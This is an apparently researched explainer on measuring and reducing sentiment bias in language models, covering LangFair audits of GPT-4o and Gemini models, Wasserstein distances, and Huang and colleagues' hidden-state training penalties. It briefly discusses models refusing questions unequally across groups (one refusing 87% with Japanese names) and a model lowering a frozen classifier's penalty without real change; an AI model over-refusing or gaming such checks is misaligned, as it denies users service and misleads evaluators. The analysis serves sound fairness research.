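One set contains 1,000 unfinished phrases chosen because they tend to lead to toxic text, and another contains 1,000 mild ones. A third asks for summaries of 1,000 dialogues. The fourth has 96 prompts that express an opinion about a group, mostly a gender stereotype, and ask whether the model agrees. The last is the set of open-ended templates, such as "The woman should work as a". Bouchard compared male and female versions of the prompts, and measured the following sentiment distances:

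| Model | Toxic phrases | Mild phrases | Summaries | Stereotypes | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.043 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.002 | 0.137 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.019 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.008 |

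All but one of the 25 distances are below 0.05, and the median is 0.010. The smallest could be due to chance.

The exception is GPT-4o mini's 0.137 on the stereotype prompts. Bouchard's classifier tends to give scores close to 0 or 1, so this distance means that the share of positive responses was roughly 14 percentage points higher for male prompts. The gap could reflect bias against women. It could also arise if GPT-4o mini rejected insulting claims about women more sternly than the same claims about men, because these prompts ask the model to judge a claim and a classifier may well rate a firm rejection as negative. Someone would have to read the responses to tell which explanation is right.

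These figures can't be compared with the 0.13 that Huang and colleagues measured for GPT-2's baker and accountant texts to show that models have become much fairer, because the two tests differ in too many ways. Bouchard varied gender instead of occupation and used another classifier. The sample code for the study also sets the temperature to 0.3 instead of 1.0, which makes a model's responses more alike. The biggest difference is how Bouchard combined the prompts.

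### What pooling can hide

Bouchard calculated the scores with LangFair, an open-source software library from CVS Health, the American health company where Bouchard works. According to the library's documentation page, *langfair.metrics.counterfactual.metrics.sentimentbias.SentimentBias*, the user provides two lists of texts, one for each group, and gets back one number. In Bouchard's sample code, one list contains every response to a male prompt and the other every response to a female prompt. The number is therefore the distance between the two groups' responses pooled across all prompts, which is twice the group fairness score for the same two groups.

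Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in this number, as they can in the group score. Suppose a model summarises dialogues about health more gloomily when the patient is a woman, and dialogues about money more gloomily when the customer is a man. The pooled sentiment scores for women and men can then have the same distribution, giving a distance of zero even though swapping the gender changed the tone of every summary.

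Bouchard's open-ended templates seem especially prone to this problem. Some concern work, such as "was hired as a", and others concern reputation or character, such as "is known as a", and GPT-2's gender gap changed direction between these two kinds of prompt. But pooling probably hid little here, because nearly all the responses scored close to 1 and had little room to differ. It could hide more in the unfinished phrases and the summaries, where many responses scored near 0 and many others near 1.

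Sorting the prompts by subject and reporting a pooled distance for each subject, with its direction, would reveal the opposite gaps in health and money while keeping thousands of texts in each comparison. Calculating a distance for each prompt and averaging the results, as Huang and colleagues do, would work less well here because Bouchard drew only 25 responses for each unfinished phrase and each dialogue. With so few, chance alone would produce an average distance of about 0.09 if the scores were evenly spread, which would hide gaps of the size in the table.

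Another problem is that LangFair, by default, scores texts with VADER and measures only how negative they are. A model that praised men warmly and wrote blandly about women could then get a distance near zero, because neither set of texts is negative. Bouchard's experiments avoided this by using a version of RoBERTa trained to classify sentiment, but a company that used the default settings would not.

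### When nearly every answer is positive

Almost all the responses to the open-ended prompts were highly positive, whichever gender the prompt mentioned. The distances on these prompts are small partly for that reason. If the average score is $1-\delta_A$ for one group and $1-\delta_B$ for the other, the areas under their cumulative distributions are $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$. The area between the two curves can't exceed the sum, so

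$$W_1 \le \delta_A + \delta_B$$

An assistant whose texts are nearly all positive will pass almost any test of sentiment bias, even if those texts are full of flattering stereotypes. If both groups have an average sentiment score of 0.98, for example, the distance between their score distributions can't exceed 0.04.

Bouchard's other measures suggest that the content did vary. One of them converts each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then computes the cosine similarity of paired responses, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.51 to 0.57 on the open-ended prompts, compared with 0.89 to 0.91 on the dialogue summaries. Bouchard concludes that the models' responses differ systematically by group.

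The similarity figures don't establish that because, as with CAFFE's failure rates, there is no baseline showing how much two responses to the same prompt differ. Two responses to "The man should work as a" might suggest a carpenter and a teacher, while two summaries of the same dialogue have much less room to differ. Different content also isn't necessarily unfair. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), which proposes a training method for consistent behaviour across groups, requires models to behave similarly on whatever matters to the task, but doesn't require identical text. A change in phrasing usually isn't relevant to fairness, though a change in the suggested career clearly is.

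On two of the five sets of prompts, the model with the lowest sentiment distance also had the largest share of responses flagged by a classifier that detects stereotypes. On the open-ended prompts, GPT-4o had a sentiment distance of 0.000, but the classifier flagged 7.7% of its responses, the highest share among the five models. On the stereotype prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a sentiment distance of 0.009, but the classifier flagged 28.4% of its responses. The classifier makes mistakes, however, and it may flag a response that repeats a stereotype in order to reject it.

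### When the model refuses to answer

Refusals can also bring a score close to zero. Suppose a share $r$ of the responses about each group is the same stock refusal. The refusals have identical sentiment scores and cancel out, so the measured distance is $1-r$ times the distance between the other responses. If a model refuses 80% of the time, a distance of 0.20 between the other responses shrinks to 0.04.

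When a model seldom answers, a low score reflects its refusals and doesn't show that it has no preference between groups. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) found in *Silenced Biases* that refusals which benchmarks count as fair can conceal such preferences.

Differences in refusal rates can also widen the measured gap between groups if refusals count as wrong answers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested whether models could reason correctly about words for likelihood when the names in the questions changed. One model refused 46% of the questions with Indian names and 87% of those with Japanese names. Its accuracy varied by about 21 percentage points between nationalities when refusals counted as wrong, but by only about six points on the questions it answered.

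Unequal refusals could create a large sentiment distance in the same way. If refusals scored 0.3 and every other response scored 0.7, refusal rates of 46% and 87% for two groups would produce a distance of about 0.16, even with no difference in tone between their other responses. Refusing one group's questions more often is also unequal treatment, but it needs a different fix from hostile wording. It makes sense to report each group's refusal rate separately, along with the sentiment distance with and without refusals.

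### Other audits in 2026

Several audits published in 2026 cover nationality, religion and names, but most measure something other than the sentiment of free text. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) tested six systems in four languages for stereotypes about gender, race and religion, using posts from Reddit. Religion had the highest pooled score in every combination of system and language. The race test compared only white and Black people, the religion test compared only Christians and Muslims, and Reddit users aren't representative of any country. Even so, the result suggests that Bouchard's scores, which cover only gender, may not show how the same models write about religion.

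For nationality, *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) compared four models' rankings of countries with a reference ranking meant to be unbiased. Three models ranked China below its reference position in all seven topics, and the fourth did so in six. If the reference is sound, this comparison can show that a model ranks a country too low, whereas a Wasserstein distance only shows that the sentiment scores for two countries differ.

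The evidence on names is mixed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes two recent studies. Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group, such as a name or an explicit label, changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways, and that the size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. Vohra and Ravikiran tested job applications, loan applications and medical triage cases that were identical except for the name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and asking for a rating instead of a ranking affected results about as much as the names did. Both studies concern models' responses and decisions more broadly, so they don't show whether models write equally warmly about people with different names.

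Developers' own reports don't necessarily fill this gap. The bias and integrity section of Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), but none of these tests compares distributions of sentiment.

BBQ contains questions about people from different groups. In one example, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old meet new members of a book club, and the question is which of them was forgetful. With no further information, the right answer is that nobody can tell. A second version adds that the 22-year-old couldn't remember some of the members' names, which makes the 22-year-old the right answer. Mythos 5.1 answered 100% of the first kind of question correctly and 89.9% of the second.

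BBQ also has a bias score, which is positive if errors favour stereotypes and negative if they go against them. It was 0.03% for the first kind of question and −0.91% for the second. Anthropic says the second score is negative because the model answers "cannot be determined" slightly more often when the right answer would confirm a stereotype, which is a small example of unequal abstention.

These are good results, but BBQ only tests which answer a model chooses. A model could answer every question correctly and still write a colder reference letter for the 78-year-old.

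Anthropic's test of political even-handedness is closer to Huang and colleagues' method, because it compares responses to paired prompts. It uses 1,350 pairs that take opposing political positions, and a Claude model grades whether the two responses are similar in depth and quality. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The same design could work for pairs that differ in nationality, religion or name, with a sentiment score added to the grades. The computation required is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the sentiment test on the largest Gopher model took about 0.002% as much computation as training the model.

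## Two training penalties that bring the distributions closer

The most direct way to shrink a Wasserstein distance is to add it to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. In 2019 Jiang and colleagues did this for classifiers that make decisions about people. Huang and colleagues wanted the same result for generated text but judged that this would take too much computation. They instead penalised the difference between a language model's internal states for two groups, which takes less computation.

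### Penalising the distance itself

Jiang and colleagues started from logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each fact about a person by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise a prediction loss $J_D$. Their version minimises

$$J(\theta) = \alpha J_D(\theta) + (1-\alpha)\,\beta \sum_{a} W_1(P_a, \bar{P})$$

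Here $P_a$ is the distribution of scores for group $a$, $\bar{P}$ is a common target, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between accuracy and fairness. The target is the Wasserstein barycentre, the distribution with the smallest average distance from the groups' distributions, weighted by group size. Jiang and colleagues proved that moving every group to this target makes their score distributions equal while changing as few decisions as possible, averaged over all thresholds.

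Suppose a group's scores are 0.2 and 0.8 and the target's are 0.3 and 0.7. Matching the sorted lists pairs 0.2 with 0.3 and 0.8 with 0.7, so the distance is 0.1. It falls if the low score rises or the high one drops, and each update pushes every score towards its partner. For $n$ sorted scores $s_{(i)}$ and targets $t_{(i)}$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta W_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{sign}\left(s_{(i)} - t_{(i)}\right) \nabla_\theta\, s_{(i)}$$

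This works because each score changes smoothly with the weights. Jiang and colleagues computed the target once and redid the matching at each update, which took about 0.02 seconds on average. They tested the method on four public datasets. In the table, "distance" is the sum over pairs of groups, so it isn't comparable between datasets with different numbers of groups. "Error" is the average over thresholds.

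| Prediction | Groups | Distance before and after | Error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 4, by race and gender | 0.806, 0.044 | 19.8%, 20.8% |
| Good or bad credit risk | 2, by age | 0.103, 0.003 | 31.9%, 31.1% |
| Customer takes a term deposit | 5, by age | 0.61, 0.050 | 13.8%, 15.1% |
| Community has high crime | 8, by racial make-up | 7.649, 0.039 | 19.5%, 31.5% |

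The distance fell almost to zero in every dataset, and in three of them the average error barely changed. In the crime dataset, the penalised classifier had no gap between groups at a threshold of 0.5, but it was wrong 31.3% of the time. About 30% of the communities count as high-crime by definition, so a classifier that labelled none of them high-crime would be wrong about as often. The penalised classifier had probably stopped telling communities apart, which satisfies any test of equal treatment. Jiang and colleagues chose the settings with the smallest distance, and some of the settings they tried removed the prediction loss, so their procedure favoured fairness over accuracy.

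### Why generated text is harder

A logistic regression produces one score per person with almost no computation, but estimating a prompt's sentiment distribution requires generating many texts. Huang and colleagues call it "prohibitively expensive" to do this for every prefix (the part of a training passage up to a given word) and its counterfactual.

A rough calculation supports them. When they trained their news model to reduce bias, each update used 16 passages, or about 8,000 tokens if each passage had 512. Suppose each passage contains one group word, and the trainer samples 1,000 continuations of 50 tokens for the prefix and another 1,000 for its counterfactual. Each update would then require generating 1.6 million tokens, about 200 times as many. Over the 50,000 updates they ran, the total would be 80 billion tokens, more than the model processed in its entire original training. Using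 50 continuations instead of 1,000 would reduce the number of generated tokens by 95%, but it would raise the sampling noise floor to about 0.06 for evenly spread scores, half the gap between the baker and accountant texts.

Sampling also breaks the chain of derivatives that Jiang and colleagues' method relies on. If a small change in the model's parameters raises the probability of "bake" from 0.30 to 0.31, most draws give the same word as before. The sentiment classifier scores only the word drawn, so as the parameters change, the score of a sampled text stays constant and then jumps. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so it can't be used to determine how to adjust the parameters.

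Reinforcement learning offers a way round this. Instead of differentiating the score, the trainer makes whole texts more or less likely according to their scores. For texts $y$ sampled from a prompt $x$,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[S(y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[S(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

which requires only the score of each text and the model's probability of writing it. The same approach could, in principle, minimise the Wasserstein distance. Differentiating the area between the cumulative distributions $F$ and $G$ for groups A and B gives each text about A with score $s$ a cost of

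$$c(s) = \int_s^1 \mathrm{sign}\left(F(t) - G(t)\right) dt$$

and each text about B the opposite cost. If A's scores are lower throughout, $c(s)$ is $1-s$. Training would then make gloomy texts about A and cheerful texts about B less likely until the curves met.

By 2026 researchers were training on sampled texts in a similar way. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* trains on pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. It uses GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and favours those with above-average rewards. One variant penalises the gap between the two prompts' average rewards, so it compares the groups, but on average general quality scores rather than distributions of sentiment. *Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models* (2025) rewards each answer for how likely a classifier is to label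 it neutral, along with its relevance, fluency and other qualities. That reward scores each answer separately, so two groups could get equally "neutral" answers that still differ in warmth.

### Comparing hidden states instead

Huang and colleagues avoid sampling. Their models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the token has a hidden state, a list of 1,024 numbers that combines information about the token and the words before it. The model uses these numbers to compute the probabilities of the next word. If a prefix and its counterfactual led to identical hidden states throughout, the model would continue both in the same way, so their sentiment distributions would match. Hidden states also change smoothly with the parameters, so ordinary training can make them more similar.

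Each comparison pairs a prefix that ends with a group word with a counterfactual that changes only that last token. For example, a prefix ending in "My friend is a baker" gets a counterfactual ending in "My friend is a accountant". If a passage mentions Jake twice, the prefix that ends at the second mention keeps the first "Jake" and replaces only the second. As a result, some training pairs are ungrammatical or mix two people. The swap rule for measuring bias differs in that it changes every occurrence.

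**Embedding regularisation** compares the hidden states directly. (Huang and colleagues also call hidden states contextual embeddings.) Let $h^{(j)}(x)$ be the hidden state after layer $j$ at the last token of prefix $x$, in a model with $L$ layers. They average the last two,

$$\bar{h}(x) = \frac{h^{(L-1)}(x) + h^{(L)}(x)}{2}$$

and penalise the cosine distance between the averages for the prefix and its counterfactual:

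$$d = 1 - \frac{\bar{h}(x) \cdot \bar{h}(\tilde{x})}{\|\bar{h}(x)\|\,\|\bar{h}(\tilde{x})\|}$$

The distance is 0 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they are opposite. Huang and colleagues used the last two layers partly because earlier research found that later layers represent higher-level meaning, which should include sentiment. They also found that averaging over too many layers made the difference between the two prefixes very small, which left little for the penalty to reduce.

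Later studies cast doubt on the claim about sentiment. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect sentiment from each layer of three Llama models. The best classifiers used the middle layers and reached about 90% accuracy on film reviews. The Llama models are newer than Huang and colleagues' models and have a somewhat different design, so the best layers may differ, but the last two layers are no longer an obvious choice.

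Embedding regularisation does not use sentiment, so it would work unchanged for regard or any other property of the text. But it penalises every difference between bakers and accountants, including the legitimate ones.

**Sentiment regularisation** is meant to remove only differences in sentiment. A small classifier $f$ takes the hidden states as input, and the penalty is the cosine distance between $f(h(x))$ and $f(h(\tilde{x}))$. Huang and colleagues describe the classifier as a projection onto the part of the hidden state that carries sentiment. If the projection were perfect, training could equalise sentiment while preserving all the other information the model encodes about the two occupations.

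For this to work, the classifier must output more than one number. Any two positive numbers point in the same direction, so the cosine distance between scores of 0.1 and 0.9 is zero. Huang and colleagues note that the output can have several dimensions, and suggest using one of the classifier's hidden layers.

### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state has three numbers instead of 1,024. One represents the subject (positive for kitchens, negative for offices), one represents tone, and one represents everything the two prefixes share.

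| | Second-to-last layer | Last layer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "baker" | (1, 1, 2) | (3, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 2) |
| "accountant" | (−1, −1, 2) | (−3, −1, 2) | (−2, −1, 2) |

Both averages have length 3, and their dot product is −4 − 1 + 4 = −1. The embedding penalty is therefore 1 + 1/9, or about 1.11.

For sentiment regularisation, suppose the classifier uses only tone and returns the probabilities of positive and negative sentiment, (0.8, 0.2) for "baker" and (0.2, 0.8) for "accountant". The dot product is 0.32 and the squared length of each is 0.68, so the penalty is 1 − 0.32/0.68, or about 0.53.

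Now suppose training removes the difference in tone, so the averages become (2, 0, 2) and (−2, 0, 2). The classifier returns (0.5, 0.5) for both, and the sentiment penalty drops to zero. The embedding penalty is still 1, because the subjects differ. It reaches zero only when the model represents a baker and an accountant the same way.

### The three training steps

Huang and colleagues train in three steps, because the penalties are useful only once the hidden states carry meaning.

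1. They train a language model in the usual way, to predict each next token.
2. They train the sentiment classifier on that model's hidden states. It has three layers, with 128 units in each hidden layer. Google's sentiment service supplies the labels, and they keep only sentences that it rates above 0.7 or below −0.7 on its scale from −1 to 1.
3. They freeze the classifier and continue training the language model, using only text that contains a group word, with one of the two penalties added. The loss is $\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fairness}}$, where $\lambda$ is the regularisation strength.

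| | Wikipedia model | News model |
|---|---|---|
| Training articles | 28,475 | About 14.6 million |
| Layers | 18 | 48 |
| Step 1: updates, passages per update | 250,000, 512 | 500,000, 256 |
| Step 2: labelled sentences | 369,594 | 28,957,245 |
| Step 2: classifier accuracy | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Step 3: updates, passages per update | 25,000, 32 | 50,000, 16 |

The classifier's accuracy is high partly because the test sentences passed the same filter, which left only strongly positive or negative ones. Huang and colleagues excluded neutral sentences because the classifier worked better without them. But most prefixes that end in an occupation are neutral, and the accuracy figures don't measure how the classifier handles them.

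Step 3 is short. It covers 800,000 passages in each model, about 0.6% as many as step 1, at a tenth of the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. It took 3 to 15 hours on 16 processor cores, compared with the 128 cores of step 1. One update works like this:

```
x      = a training passage that contains a group word
i      = the position of that word
prefix = x[1..i]
swap   = prefix, with its last token replaced by another group's word

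h1 = hidden states at position i for prefix
h2 = hidden states at position i for swap

embedding regularisation:  u, v = average of last two layers of h1, of h2
sentiment regularisation:  u, v = f(h1), f(h2)      (f stays frozen)

fairness = 1 - dot(u, v) / (length(u) * length(v))
loss     = next_token_loss(x) + lambda * fairness
change the language model's parameters slightly to reduce loss
```

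The next-token loss uses only the original passage, so a sentence about a baker's oven never trains the model to expect ovens after "accountant". Some other methods add the swapped sentences to the training text.

$\lambda$ sets the weight of the cosine-distance penalty relative to the next-token loss. After step 1, the news model had a next-token loss of about 2.9 per token. At $\lambda = 100$, reducing the cosine distance by 0.01 lowers the total loss as much as reducing the next-token loss by 1, which would be a very large improvement in prediction. Huang and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 1 to 1,000.

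### Why a small penalty doesn't guarantee a small distance

Huang and colleagues do not prove that a small penalty implies a small Wasserstein distance, and the structure of a transformer suggests that no such proof is possible. The penalty compares hidden states at the group word in the last two layers, but the words that follow depend on much more than those states.

*Attend First, Consolidate Later* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2024) describes the mechanism. When a transformer processes a token, each layer attends to the states that the layer below it produced for earlier tokens. The top layer has no layer above it, so later tokens never use its state for the group word. That state affects only the prediction of the next word. In the 48-layer news model, later tokens can use 48 versions of the group word, from the initial input to the output of layer 47. Of these, the penalty covers only the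 output of layer 47.

A model could therefore keep "baker" and "accountant" distinct in layer 10 and make them identical in the last two layers. When processing "and we" in "My friend is a baker, and we", it could use the occupation's layer 10 state to generate only praise for the baker and only abuse for the accountant. The penalty would be zero, but the Wasserstein distance would be 1. Averaging the last two layers can also hide differences between the words. If one word has the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) in those layers and the other has (0, 1) and (1, 0), both average to (0.5, 0.5), even though their states are orthogonal in each layer.

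Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's experiments suggest that the lower layers matter. They asked three models with 32 layers questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the hidden state for "Italy" with the one for "France" from another prompt. The models still answered "Rome" when the replacement was in the top third of the layers, but answered "Paris" when it was lower down. By its top layers, a model has already taken in the relevant information from earlier words, so equalising those layers at the country's name would not affect the answer. However, the experiments altered models that were already trained, whereas Huang and colleagues' penalty changes the parameters, which can affect every layer.

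A guarantee would need control over every later word. Let $\delta_t$ be the average difference, in total variation, between the model's next-token probabilities for the two prompts at step $t$, given the same text so far. Because sentiment scores lie between 0 and 1,

$$W_1(P_S(x), P_S(\tilde{x})) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t$$

Small differences in word choice can add up to a large difference in tone. With a difference of 0.01 at each of 50 tokens, the bound is 0.5, nearly four times the distance between the baker and accountant texts.

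*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* tested a penalty of this stricter kind. Its "response matching" method penalises the difference in next-token probabilities at every step of an answer, using Jensen-Shannon divergence. The model did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no fairness tests. In free writing, its answers to the two prompts began alike and then diverged, sometimes because the model inserted short phrases about the person's race or gender. Language-model judges gave higher scores to a method that compared the rewards of whole sampled answers. Since matching the probabilities at every step left such differences, matching one hidden state is unlikely to remove them all.

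Hidden states can also be far apart when behaviour is similar. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer a question the same way whether or not the user had suggested a wrong answer. One method matched hidden states and the other trained on the words of the answer. Both worked about equally well, but in Google's small Gemma 3 4B model, training on the words pushed the hidden states further apart, and training on hidden states hardly improved the match in words. The cosine distance is therefore a poor guide to how differently a model treats two prompts.

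Their results also support covering more layers. Before any training, they copied hidden states from the neutral version of each question into the version with the user's suggestion. A 2-billion-parameter model resisted the wrong suggestion 86% of the time when they copied every layer, 65% when they copied a single layer, and 49% with no copying. Their training penalty covers all layers and applies to the words after the inserted suggestion, where the model has already begun to use the suggestion. Huang and colleagues could have similarly compared hidden states at the words after "baker" and "accountant". They found that averaging many layers into one vector hid the differences, but adding up a separate distance for each layer would avoid that.

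### What the sentiment classifier can miss

Sentiment regularisation has the same gaps and adds others, because it equalises only what the classifier detects. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that models store the sentiment of a passage at commas, full stops and names as well as at emotional words. They located a direction in the hidden states that tracks sentiment and removed it while a model classified film reviews. This eliminated 76% of the model's advantage over guessing, and removing the direction only at commas eliminated 36%.

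Five of Huang and colleagues' ten occupation templates put a comma directly after the occupation, as in "My friend is a baker, and we", and three put a full stop. If their models also summarise sentiment at punctuation, much of the information that shapes the continuation is one token after the token the penalty applies to.

Sentiment may not be neatly separable from the rest of the hidden state either. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote positive and negative versions of 221 events, each in eight styles, such as formal or child-friendly. They found a direction common to the positive-negative differences in all the styles, but removing it from the difference between an individual pair left 83% to 91% of that difference's length. Some of the remainder must be ordinary content, since good and bad outcomes involve different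 facts, but part of it varied systematically with style. Huang and colleagues' classifier can combine many directions, but it was trained on news or Wikipedia sentences with strong sentiment, so it could easily miss sentiment that takes another form.

A more basic problem is that the classifier is trained to predict the sentiment of existing sentences, while the Wasserstein distance depends on the sentiment of text the model has yet to generate. "I saw news about Syria" and "I saw news about Iceland" are both neutral so far. A classifier could correctly give them the same score, leaving nothing to penalise, even if the model were about to describe a bombing in one case and a festival in the other. The penalty helps only to the extent that the current sentiment encoded in the hidden state also predicts the sentiment of the continuation. Training the classifier on the average score of sampled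 continuations would target this more directly, but it would require generating those samples once, in step 2.

Because the classifier is frozen while the language model keeps changing in step 3, the model can also lower the penalty without making the sentiment equal, by representing sentiment in a way that the classifier no longer detects. Retraining the classifier from time to time would expose this.

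Both penalties still lowered the measured fairness scores, probably because all the layers train together. Pushing the top layers towards each other also changes the layers below, which the model draws on when it processes later words. But a low penalty is not by itself evidence of fairness, and only sampling the texts again can show whether the distance fell.

### When the penalty is too strong

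If the embedding penalty reaches zero, the last two layers carry nothing, on average, that distinguishes a sheriff from a designer. Minimizing the next-token loss works against this, because knowing the occupation helps to predict the words that follow. Suppose using the occupation lowers the next-token loss by 0.02 but requires hidden states a cosine distance of 0.01 apart. At $\lambda = 1$ the penalty is 0.01, so the total loss is lower if the model uses the occupation. At $\lambda = 100$ the penalty is 1, fifty times the benefit, so the model does better by ignoring it.

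Huang and colleagues give an example at $\lambda = 1{,}000$. They prompted the model with "I got a new job as a sheriff. Starting next week, I will be" and the same opening with "designer", using the same random numbers to draw the words. Both continuations start "back for a hiring and replication at the SureStart", stay similar for much of their length, and never mention police or clothes. The model is almost perfectly fair here because it writes similar, irrelevant text about both occupations.

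The model in this example evidently didn't use its lower layers to retain the occupation for later in the text, although in principle it could have, since the penalty doesn't apply to them. Treating the two words alike from an early layer may be the easiest way to make the top layers match, but Huang and colleagues didn't examine the lower layers to check.

Sentiment regularisation should avoid this outcome, since the penalty falls to zero once the classifier's outputs match. How well it does so depends on what the classifier uses as evidence. A classifier trained on news can learn to treat police vocabulary itself as a sign of negative sentiment. Matching its outputs for "sheriff" and "designer" then removes some of the language model's knowledge of what sheriffs do, and a larger $\lambda$ removes more of it.

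## What the two penalties achieved and what they cost

At their strongest settings, both penalties cut the average distance between groups by roughly a third to a half, but the texts became much less relevant to their prompts. Huang and colleagues tested the penalties on two Transformer-XL models (transformers that also keep hidden states from the preceding passage), a news model with 708 million parameters and a Wikipedia model with 257 million. They trained separate copies for countries, occupations and names, with $\lambda$ between 1 and 100 for embedding regularisation and up to 1,000 for sentiment regularisation.

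### How far the distances fell

The paper's final version (2020) shows the fairness scores in charts, but the first version (2019) gives many of them in tables. Both versions appear to describe the same models, because their perplexities match. The table below combines results from both for the news model, using individual fairness scores from Google's classifier.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 18 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. The semantic similarity score is the share of continuations that are close enough in meaning to the prompt.

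| Attribute | Penalty | Individual fairness | Perplexity | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | None | 0.0210 | 17.9 | 33.9% |
| Country | Embedding, λ = 100 | 0.0114 | 18.1 | 24.2% |
| Country | Sentiment, λ = 1,000 | 0.0102 | 18.1 | 23.7% |
| Occupation | None | 0.0196 | 17.9 | 17.9% |
| Occupation | Embedding, λ = 100 | 0.0098 | 18.5 | 5.9% |
| Occupation | Sentiment, λ = 1,000 | 0.0107 | 17.9 | 8.4% |
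| Name | None | 0.0161 | 17.9 | 14.3% |
| Name | Embedding, λ = 100 | 0.0100 | 18.1 | 7.5% |
| Name | Sentiment, λ = 1,000 | 0.0106 | 17.9 | 9.5% |

Averaged over all thresholds and pairs of occupations, the shares of positive texts differed by about 2 percentage points before the penalty and about 1 point afterwards. The initial gap was already small, far below the distance of 0.13 between GPT-2's baker and accountant texts.

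In the Wikipedia model, the largest improvement was again for occupations, from 0.0165 to 0.0079 with embedding regularisation at $\lambda = 10$. The smallest was for names, from 0.0177 to 0.0145 with sentiment regularisation at $\lambda = 100$.

Group fairness scores mostly fell too. The first version adds up the groups' distances instead of averaging them, but dividing by the number of groups gives the usual score. For countries in the news model, this score fell from 0.0142 to 0.0062 with embedding regularisation and to 0.0048 with sentiment regularisation. The one exception was names in the Wikipedia model, where sentiment regularisation raised the score slightly, from about 0.0029 to 0.0034.

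A larger $\lambda$ usually reduced the measured bias. For countries in the news model, raising it from 100 to 1,000 lowered the individual score under sentiment regularisation from 0.0158 to 0.0102. The Wikipedia model gained less from stronger penalties. With embedding regularisation, its individual score for countries was slightly worse at $\lambda = 10$ (0.0072) than at $\lambda = 1$ (0.0064). Huang and colleagues added the BERT classifier in the final version of the paper and report the same overall trends with all three classifiers.

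Some of the remaining distance is sampling noise. With 1,000 texts per prompt, a perfectly fair model would still show a distance of about 0.014 if its scores were evenly spread, but every penalised model in the table scores below that. Google's ratings must therefore be bunched together, which lowers the noise to about 0.01 at most. The real gaps may have shrunk by more than the table suggests.

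### The loss of relevance

To compute the semantic similarity score, Huang and colleagues converted the prompt and the continuation into lists of numbers with Google's universal sentence encoder. A continuation counts as similar if the cosine similarity of the two lists is above 0.4. For the baker prompt, the text about getting together to bake cookies scores only 0.301 and counts as irrelevant, while one about baking a cake from scratch just passes at 0.402. The score therefore understates how often the texts are on topic and is more useful for comparing models than as an absolute figure.

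The loss is large by that comparison. For occupations in the news model, the score fell by two thirds with embedding regularisation and by about half with sentiment regularisation. In the Wikipedia model, it fell from 40.3% to about 23%. The first version used a looser test, which compared each text with the group word alone and set the threshold at 0.2. On that test, the news model's score for occupations fell from 49.4% to 28.6% with embedding regularisation, a drop of 42% rather than the 67% found with the stricter test.

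The models also repeated the group word less often. Before any penalty, 31.1% of the Wikipedia model's continuations about countries repeated the country's name. This fell to 4.3% with embedding regularisation at $\lambda = 100$ and 2.1% with sentiment regularisation at $\lambda = 1{,}000$. For people's names, the share fell from 53.5% to 0.2% with embedding regularisation and 11.1% with sentiment regularisation.

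At $\lambda = 1{,}000$, embedding regularisation produced the nearly identical, irrelevant texts for "sheriff" and "designer". Huang and colleagues present this model, which has a semantic similarity score of 4.9%, as an extreme case. But the occupation model at $\lambda = 100$ scores only 5.9%, compared with 17.9% for the baseline, so most of the drop in relevance had already occurred at that setting.

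Huang and colleagues write in the published abstract that the penalties retain "comparable levels of perplexity and semantic similarity". Semantic similarity stayed comparable only at the milder settings. With sentiment regularisation at $\lambda = 100$, for example, the news model's individual score for names improved by 17%, while semantic similarity fell only from 14.3% to 13.2%. Another version of the abstract reports a 14–16% improvement in the fairness metrics, which is less than the strongest settings would give.

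Some of the improvement may have come from texts that ignore the group word. Like stock refusals, these texts shrink the distance if their sentiment distribution is the same for every group. If the share of texts that reflect the word falls by half, the distance also falls by half, even if the sentiment distribution for each group is unchanged in the texts that still reflect it.

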